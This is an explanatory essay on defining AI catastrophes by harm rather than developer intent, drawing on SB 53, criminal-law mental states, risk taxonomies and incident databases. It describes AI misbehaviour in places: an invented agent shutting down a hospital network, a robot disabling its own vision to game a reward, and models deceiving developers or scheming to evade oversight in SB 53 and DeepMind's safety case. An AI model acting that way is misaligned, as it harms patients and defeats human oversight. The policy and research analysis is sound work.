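# Defining AI catastrophe by its effects rather than developer intent

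## What it means to define a catastrophe by its effects

An effects-based definition of an AI catastrophe identifies it by the kind and size of the harm, such as the number of deaths, the cost of the damage and whether it can be undone, rather than by what the AI system's developer intended. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. It places duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of those duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute's text, which defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute also sets conditions on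 what the model must do, such as evading its developer's control, but none on what the developer intended.

The alternative is to define an event by the purpose behind it, and genocide is the standard legal example. Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention, reprinted in the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, lists five acts, including killing members of a group and forcibly transferring its children. Each counts as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group and targets the victims because they belong to it. A massacre without that intent is not genocide, however many people die, though it may be another grave crime. Intending only to disperse the group is not enough. The United Nations regards intent as the hardest element to determine. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Introduction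 to the Definition of Genocide* explains that tribunals can infer intent from facts and circumstances when explicit evidence is missing. Tribunals also need to distinguish intent from motive. A government that sets out to destroy a group has the required intent even if its motive is to win a counter-insurgency.

US aviation rules, by contrast, define an accident by its effects. Under eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an aircraft accident is an occurrence in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. It must happen between the time anyone boards "with the intention of flight" and the time everyone has got off. The definition mentions no other intention, but it specifies how severe the effects must be. For instance, a hospital stay of more than 48 hours makes an injury serious, while dented skin on the aircraft does not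 count as substantial damage.

One consequence is that "accident" covers events nobody would call accidents in conversation. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight with 150 people on board waited until he was alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend, kept the door locked and flew into the French Alps. The BEA, France's air safety investigators, titled their page on the crash *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, and directly below the title they describe the event as "deliberate flight into terrain".

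### Why leave intent out

The main reason for following the aviation model with AI is that a developer need not want a disaster to cause one. Governments put this on record at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the risks to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", partly because nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do. California's legislature used a similar pair, "malicious uses and malfunctions", in the findings that open SB 53. (Researchers often add structural risk, which arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, with no single malicious or faulty act behind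 it.)

Some descriptions of AI safety also use intent to narrow the definition, but in the opposite way, by covering only behaviour that nobody wanted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, quote the phrase "unintended and harmful behavior" from an influential 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues. Applied literally to catastrophes, that wording would exclude one caused by a company that built a destructive system and used it exactly as planned.

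Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose judging a concept by the purposes it ought to serve, and one purpose they choose for "AI safety" is reducing the harm that AI systems cause. They are writing about the boundaries of a research field and prefer not to separate catastrophes from everyday harms such as bias, so they don't advocate casualty thresholds. But their test can also be applied to definitions of catastrophe. If the purpose is to reduce deaths, a definition that first requires establishing the developer's intent serves it poorly, because intent is hard to prove after the event and there may be no bad intent to find beforehand.

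### One disaster, four developers

An invented case makes the distinctions easier to keep hold of. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running code or using websites, shuts down a hospital network. Sixty people die and the property damage comes to $1.4 billion. There are four versions of the story, identical in all of this and different only in the developer's state of mind:

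- In version A the developer wanted the disaster.
- In version B the developer had explicit warnings that the agent could do this, ignored them and released it.
- In version C the developer did not notice the risk, but should have.
- In version D the developer took all reasonable care, and the agent shut the network down anyway.

All four versions clear both of California's numbers. A definition built like the one for genocide would catch A and nothing else.

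Lawyers rank the four by mental state, or *mens rea*. The ranking that dominates American criminal law comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures (Antill, *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*). The first four rows below condense the definitions on UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* page. The last row is for a developer who meets none of them.

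| Mental state | Test, as applied to a result | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | A |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | B, if the warnings were that strong |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | B |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | C |
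| No fault | None of the above | D |

The top two levels, purpose and knowledge, are easy to confuse. LawShelf, which offers online law courses, distinguishes them with the example of a woman who bombs a plane carrying a hundred people in order to kill two of them. She kills the two purposely and the other 98 knowingly, since she doesn't want them to die but is sure they will. Similarly, a developer that only wanted to disable the hospitals' billing system, but knew that this would also disable the intensive care units, would harm the patients knowingly but not purposely.

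Recklessness requires a risk that is "unjustifiable" as well as "substantial". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which follows the Code here, quotes the drafters' example of a surgeon, who may knowingly take a large risk for a proper purpose without being reckless. So version B is a case of recklessness only if the developer had no good enough reason to go ahead. A real developer would claim to have had one, probably by pointing to the agent's benefits.

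Recklessness and negligence involve the same sort of risk but differ in whether the person noticed it. Under the Code, failing to notice the risk counts as negligence only if it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. In a civil claim for compensation, an ordinary lapse from reasonable care is usually enough. The developer in version C could therefore owe damages without having committed a crime.

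Proof of a higher mental state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a law against recklessly causing death covers A as well as B. Where a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. By default, then, criminal liability covers A and B but not C, and a legislature that wants to include lower mental states must say so plainly.

Legislatures sometimes create regulatory offences that require no intent or awareness of wrongdoing, typically those concerning food, drugs, traffic and liquor. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 232* quotes the Supreme Court's 1943 explanation that such laws put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". That phrase would fit the developer in version D fairly well, so taking every reasonable precaution is not a defence to every charge.

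### What the definition is for

Whether a definition of catastrophe can ignore the developer's state of mind depends on what the definition is for. It can trigger safety duties before anything has gone wrong, trigger a duty to report once something has, or determine who pays compensation or faces punishment. SB 53 shows that these are separate tasks, though people argue about "the definition of catastrophe" as if they were one.

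A law that imposes safety duties needs a definition of risk that the prospect of harm is enough to meet. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" this way. Developers of frontier models with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. These duties have to apply even to developers with the best intentions, as they do, because the developers in versions C and D look much alike on the day before the shutdown.

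A law that requires reporting has to define the events to be reported, and these must have already happened. SB 53 calls them "critical safety incidents". They include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes even a single death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the duty to report depended on intent, a company would have to determine its own intent within those 15 days and then admit to it.

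Organizations define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, adopt an "effects-based working definition" of an incident that includes near misses as well as harm. They do not claim that the definition is ready for use in a statute, but the stages they distinguish are useful for describing the hospital case. The agent's tendency to shut down systems it should leave alone is a hazard, and connecting it to a working hospital turns the hazard into a situation. If a technician restores the network before any patient suffers, that is a near miss, while the 60 deaths are a harm event. Wei and Heim would count the near miss as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would presumably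 be a hazard, so anyone comparing incident counts from two sources should check which definition each uses.

SB 53 does very little of the third job. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. Causing the disaster is not a violation, so the developer would owe nothing under SB 53 for the 60 deaths themselves in any of the four versions. The statute leaves duties under other laws in place, and the ladder is relevant to those duties.

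There is a practical case for separating efforts to learn from incidents from efforts to hold someone accountable for them. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that few systems try to do both. The two goals tend to need opposite designs. A voluntary scheme meant for learning fails if the people who know most stay silent because they fear a fine.

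### The worry about blame

The main worry about effects-based definitions is that blame seems to depend on more than results. The law has long taken this seriously. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had hauled away the government's spent bomb casings in broad daylight, thinking them abandoned, and had told investigators so. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction, even though the government had lost its property just as it would have to a thief. The Court called the belief that an injury is a crime only when someone inflicts it intentionally "no provincial or transient notion", according to the text of the opinion on Justia.

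Philosophers call this difficulty moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* illustrates it with careful drivers and a dog that runs into the road, but Thomas Nagel's example, in the University of Notre Dame's *Moral Luck* notes, is closer to the hospital case. A truck driver runs over a child. If he was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but need not reproach himself, which is roughly the position in version D. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, he will blame himself for the death, as the developer in version C might. But he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had run out.

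A second developer could be as careless as the one in version C but have an agent that happened never to reach a hospital. An effects-based event definition treats the careless developer in version C and the careful one in version D alike, and does not cover the lucky one. That is tolerable for a reporting rule, since its purpose is to find out what happened, and nothing has happened yet in the lucky developer's case. A prosecutor who treated the 60 deaths as proof of guilt would be wrong about the developer in version D and would overlook the lucky one's carelessness.

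## Sorting AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risk

Before lawmakers began writing casualty thresholds into AI statutes, people who worked on AI risk mostly sorted it by intent. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) said that most people divided the risks into misuse and accident. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, such as by faking a video to disrupt politics. Accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

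### What counts as an accident

Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the phrase "unintended and harmful behavior" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines an accident as such behavior and adds that it may emerge from poor design. The paper also describes an accident more loosely as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results".

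"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, and one rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check the robot's work against it often enough. Even with the right objective, poor training can cause harm, for instance if a robot learns to clean in an office and then uses the same methods on a factory floor.

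This classification is useful for engineers but loose for anyone interested in blame. "Unintended" covers three of the four hospital developers: the one who ignored explicit warnings (version B), the one who should have noticed the risk (C) and the one who took all reasonable care (D). "Unexpected" arguably leaves out B, and "poor design" is harsh on D. Amodei and colleagues had little reason to resolve these ambiguities, since they wanted to prevent malfunctions rather than assign fault.

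Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, graded intent more finely, with four levels of what they call agency:

- An accidental failure is one that nobody foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen.
- A negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could have, and perhaps should have.
- An intentional failure is one that somebody caused deliberately but without malice.
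- A malicious failure is one that somebody set in motion in order to do harm.

This makes "accidental" narrower than it is in safety engineering, where an accident is undesired and unplanned but may be foreseeable. Scott and Yampolskiy rate preventability independently of agency, on a scale from trivially preventable to unpreventable. They code the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as negligent and preventable with some difficulty, and deepfake videos as malicious and unpreventable. They admit that such ratings are partly subjective, and they don't claim that their terms have legal meaning.

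Their scale has no level for recklessness, so it can't classify every version of the hospital case. Version A, where the developer wanted the disaster, is malicious, version C is negligent and version D is accidental. Version B doesn't fit because its developer foresaw the danger, which rules out negligence in their sense, but didn't cause the shutdown deliberately.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected instead that both "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it helped states track each other's missiles and submarines, a government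 that feared losing its ability to retaliate could escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) suggests asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent many accidents, and stopping a malicious user can prevent misuse. With a structural risk, the danger stays about the same whichever person's behavior you change. The article compares structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

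Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators initially blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Scott and Yampolskiy classified the crash as negligent. If the engineers knew they were trading away safety, "reckless" seems more accurate.

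Structural risk helps explain why people with ordinary motives take dangerous risks, rather than adding a third state of mind to accident and misuse. The developer in version B might have released its agent because a rival was about to sell hospitals a similar one. That competition wouldn't excuse the release, but holding back might not have made the patients much safer.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

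In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asks people to stop using the two-way division without caveats. He is writing about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He thinks most of it is structural, like climate change, and he expects "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" unless regulation prevents it. He objects to "misuse" because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He objects to "accident" because it suggests an unpredictable event, when the risk was obvious and people didn't take it seriously enough. He says those responsible should have known better (version C of the hospital case) and that some of them almost certainly did (version B).

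Several people replied that calling something an "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular company was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes mentioned the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault. Krueger granted that Shah had a point, but worried that blaming developers makes people think the solution is more careful developers, while the incentives to be less careful remain.

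Some replies defended the underlying distinction. Byrnes argued that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone, it matters whether the people who turned it on wanted that. In his experience, newcomers assume that the worry must be about people who did, however often he tells them otherwise. Rob Bensinger described the distinction more generally as whether the developers intended the bad outcome, and called the concepts "very natural" even if the terminology is imperfect. He also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because he thought researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning isn't about them, and everyone would end up arguing about developers' psychology instead of the AI's properties.

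Krueger responded by asking whether "intend" means that the developers sought the outcome, or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. If intending means seeking, version B's developer didn't intend the 60 deaths, and B belongs with C and D. If a known result is enough, B belongs with A. If a predictable result is enough, C probably does too, although "intended" would be a very odd word for that case.

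Bensinger's distinction works best with the narrow meaning, and as a question about the machine. In B, C and D the agent did something its developer didn't want, so an agent that reliably followed its developer's wishes would have saved the patients. In A, such an agent would have killed them. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate the developer who ignored warnings from the one who did everything right. Krueger's objection is strongest for B, where a report that only called the deaths an accident would omit the most important fact, that the developer ignored warnings. It is weaker for C, whose developer was careless but had no warnings to ignore.

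Bensinger also classifies mixed cases without trying to grade blame. If a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, Bensinger would call it an accident, because what the dictator wanted made no difference to the result. Scott and Yampolskiy would call the same failure malicious, because for them an intention to do harm is enough, whichever harm results.

By the end of the exchange, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse aren't a good dichotomy for existential risk. His example was a war in which both sides' AGIs try to win as instructed and humanity dies in the crossfire. He still thought there was a fairly clear line between an AI doing what its designers intended and an AI doing something they never wanted.

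### How researchers code intent

The meaning of "intend" also affects the statistics. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from other people's classifications. The repository's March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Coders label each risk by domain, such as privacy or misinformation, and by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether they do so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after deployment. Of the 1,480 risks that coders had enough information to label by cause, 35% are intentional, 35% are unintentional and 30% are "other", which mostly means that the source left intent unclear or allowed for both.

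These figures show what risk classifications cover. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, and the figures don't measure developers' intent. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, so version B would seem to belong with version A. The intention can also be the AI's own, as in the 5% of risks that involve an AI system intentionally causing harm after deployment. One person coded each risk, following the source's wording instead of inferring intent, and Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels.

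Other projects apply the same categories to events that have happened. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of incidents. Its editors' guide, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event". This definition is based on effects, and intent is an optional label. In July 2026 the database listed 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as "other". Intent was therefore unclear in about 1% of these incidents, compared with 30% of the risks in the repository. News reports seem unlikely to reveal intent that reliably, so I suspect the database's coders were more willing to choose between intentional and unintentional.

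The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* uses a language model to label incidents from the same database, and classifies about half of them as intentional. The repository's *Incident timeline* shows that this share has been rising, as has the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. But a fraudster's intent is not evidence of what the developer intended.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes that separation more explicit in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which divides intentional harm into harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. Version A would be harm by design, and the other three would presumably be unintentional harm, which includes AI failures. Two annotators independently classify each incident for CSET's labels in the AI Incident Database before a peer review, but mistakes still happen, according to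 the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page.

Careful coding can't supply missing facts, however. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, these databases hold only what somebody has reported publicly or volunteered. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* tells users to adapt its framework to the limits of their data. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), coders who couldn't tell whether harm had occurred assumed the worst case, as with a user whom a chatbot had persuaded to have their dog put down. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, instead requires a verbatim quotation for every label and "unknown" where there isn't one. This stricter rule is better for coding intent, because assuming the worst about a developer's state of mind would mean inventing evidence.

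In the hospital case, the first week's news would establish the deaths, the shutdown and the agent's involvement, and could easily be the same in versions B, C and D. The differences are in internal emails and test results, which a coder sees only if a court, a regulator or a whistleblower makes them public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which commits signatories to send authorities a root cause analysis of serious incidents. That should help explain what the agent did, but I'm less confident that a company would detail which warnings its managers had read.

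### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from accountability instead. They ask whether any unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If none is, they attribute the harm to "diffusion of responsibility". If one is, they ask whether it expected a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk and whether it intended harm. Their scheme is for harm to whole societies. The 60 deaths in the hospital case may not amount to that, but the questions still apply. In the table, the developer is assumed to have expected its agent to have a major impact.

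| Version | Did the developer want it? | Scott and Yampolskiy | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wanted the disaster | Yes | Malicious | Criminal or state weaponization |
| B: ignored explicit warnings | No | No matching level | Willful indifference |
| C: should have noticed | No | Negligent | Worse than expected |
| D: took all reasonable care | No | Accidental | Worse than expected |

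Willful indifference fits version B well. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a company whose automated testing shows that it can gain users by getting them to create problems for each other. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. The scheme's weakness is that it groups C and D together, because its questions are about what the creators expected, not what they should have expected.

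Defining catastrophe by its effects is most useful when there is no single developer whose intent could be assessed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. Scott and Yampolskiy code the crash as both accidental and malicious. Critch and Russell use it as their example of diffused responsibility, and argue that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several systems with different objectives are involved. The harm may also accumulate gradually, as in their story of automated companies that trade with one another until they exhaust resources people need.

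AI agents could make this more common. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how agents that start sub-agents, and language models that train other models, create chains of accountability in which no one is ultimately responsible. If the hospital agent had passed the fatal step to another company's agent, classifying the harm would require establishing two states of mind, which might differ.

### Different causes need different remedies

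An effects-based definition doesn't need any of this to trigger a safety duty or a report. But whoever then has to decide how to prevent the next disaster can't rely on the number of deaths, which is the same in all four versions. Better testing might well have saved the patients in version C. It wouldn't have helped in B, where the developer already had warnings and ignored them. B needed someone with the power to stop the release, or a penalty large enough to outweigh the profit. In A, the remedy is to keep capable systems away from people who want to do harm, and to punish those who do it. In D, it might have helped if the hospitals had kept a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

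If competition was pushing every developer to release early, punishing one of them may change little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and liability rules that all competitors know they face, and shared international norms where no single government has authority. Where responsibility is diffused, Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, because individual companies may not be able to see the danger. A regulator that recorded only the 60 deaths and the $1.4 billion could not choose among these remedies.

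## Scale: thresholds in deaths, injuries and money

The hospital case, with its 60 deaths and $1.4 billion in damage, is a catastrophe under California's definition but falls far short of OpenAI's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Whether a threshold is too high depends on what happens when something crosses it. California's definition determines which risks a company must write about and report, while OpenAI's helps the company decide which capabilities to track.

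### From one death to ten million

The OECD's incident terms set the lowest threshold, since a single death is enough for a "serious AI incident". An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope, but the definition has no numerical threshold. The hospital shutdown might therefore be a disaster in a region with only one hospital network, but not in a city where other hospitals could take the patients.

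California's first attempt at a state law, SB 1047, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and to at least $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, replaced the phrase with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and raised the damage threshold to $1 billion. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. The governor then negotiated amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 may not match the amended text. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office groups the California and New York laws with a third, Illinois's SB 315.

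AI companies have used much higher figures or none. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Meta's 2025 framework described catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gave no number. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

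Researchers who study threats to all of humanity set much higher thresholds. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify as a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would. They left the range between undefined. A U.S. Senate bill published on govinfo sets no numerical threshold. It defines global catastrophic and existential threats by their potential to seriously harm or destroy human civilization, and its examples include "intentional or accidental" threats from new technologies.

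The table lists the thresholds and their functions. Later parts of this section describe two of them in more detail, one from a draft bill by Anthropic (the AEGIS Act) and one from outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument.

| Definition | People | Money | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | One death is enough | No figure | Classifying incidents |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Safety protocols before training, a shutdown capability and audits |
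| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Publication, assessment and reporting |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | A ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Publication, reporting, outside verification and emergency orders |
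| AEGIS Act (draft) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | A court order blocking a model |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | Testing a company's safety argument |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Choosing which capabilities to track |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths qualify, 10,000 do not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not | Defining a field of research |

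SB 53 and the AEGIS draft use the same numerical thresholds for different purposes. In California, a risk above the threshold triggers paperwork requirements. Under the AEGIS draft, the government could stop a model only if the risk was above the threshold.

### What SB 53 attaches to its threshold

SB 53 first selects companies by size and then addresses risks. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds the act's threshold, must publish the framework and meet the other heavier duties. Every three months by default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk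 from using their own models internally.

The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets the size of the harm, but each company decides what evidence would show that a model could cause it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and says developers need only disclose whether and how they assess and manage such risks. A company could openly accept a higher risk than its competitors and still comply, provided it followed its own framework and didn't mislead anyone.

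SB 53's definition also affects whistleblowers. The act protects employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who expected a model to kill 30 people wouldn't meet that test. She would need evidence that the company had broken SB 53, or else rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

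SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold in its definition. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. SB 1047 would have set penalties at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

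SB 53 does not provide for routine updates to its $1 billion threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the threshold. If prices rose by 3% a year and legislators left the threshold unchanged, it would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years.

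### Comparing fifty lives with a billion dollars

US agencies compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, in 2024 dollars, and other agencies set their own values. Agencies use the value to evaluate safety rules, and it isn't meant to be the price of any particular person's life.

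At $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths come to $685 million, and it takes 73 deaths to reach $1 billion. SB 53's threshold for deaths is therefore lower in dollar terms than its threshold for property. Treating the two as equal implies a value of $20 million per life. There is no sign that legislators derived the numbers this way, but the two thresholds are of the same order of magnitude.

Injuries are harder to reconcile. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death and doesn't define "serious". The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at 10.5% of a death and one it classes as critical at 59.3%. At those rates, 51 serious injuries come to about $73 million and 51 critical ones to about $414 million. If a court borrowed the aviation rules' test for a serious injury, an incident that put 51 people in hospital for three days would cross the threshold, but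 one that killed 50 people and injured nobody else would not.

There is still a reasonable case for counting injuries. Whether a poisoned patient lives can depend on how quickly an ambulance arrives, which has little to do with how dangerous the model was. Counting the injured also means a regulator needn't wait to see who survives.

The casualty test and the identically worded test in the federal bill both set the threshold at more than 50 people, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the first as "50 or more" and Rep. Trahan's office writes "50+" for the second. Casualties and property damage aren't added together. An incident with 50 deaths and $999 million in property damage would therefore fall below both thresholds, even though the loss would be nearly $1.7 billion at the Department of Transportation's values. That is about 23 times the $73 million loss from 51 serious injuries,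 which would meet the casualty threshold.

The exact cutoff of 50 deaths matters less for a risk definition, because nobody can forecast a death toll to within one person. Before release, it is more useful to estimate the probability of more than 50 deaths. A 1% chance of 5,000 deaths and a certainty of 50 deaths have the same expected toll, but only the first can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. That is defensible if the aim is to draw attention to rare, very large disasters. However, SB 53 doesn't say how likely a harm must be, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

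The exact number of casualties is known after an incident, but it seldom decides whether the developer must report the incident, because one injury is enough if the developer lost control of the model. The threshold has more effect on harms that accumulate, because only casualties from a single incident count toward it. Ten incidents that killed 40 people each would cause 400 deaths, but none would reach the threshold.

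The money test also depends on which losses count. SB 53 excludes falls in the value of equity, so the stock market losses in the 2010 flash crash wouldn't have counted. It covers "damage to, or loss of, property", including intangible property. It is much less clear whether that includes the income a business loses while its computers are down, which could be most of the cost of a cyberattack.

### A safety case with no number

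A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months.

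The reviewers found that the safety case never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society, rather than the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had to specify the scale it meant, because society has reached no consensus. They couldn't carry out the review without a definition, so they adopted one from the literature: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

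Their choice affected the result. One step in DeepMind's argument was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two counter-examples from conventional software, neither involving stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

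The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount. Under OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, both Knight Capital's loss and the UK losses from CrowdStrike would fall far short, and DeepMind could have replied that neither case was relevant. A higher threshold for severe harm makes it easier to argue that a model cannot cause it. A company that doesn't define severe harm makes that claim hard to refute, even if it doesn't intend to.

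### The dispute over the AEGIS Act

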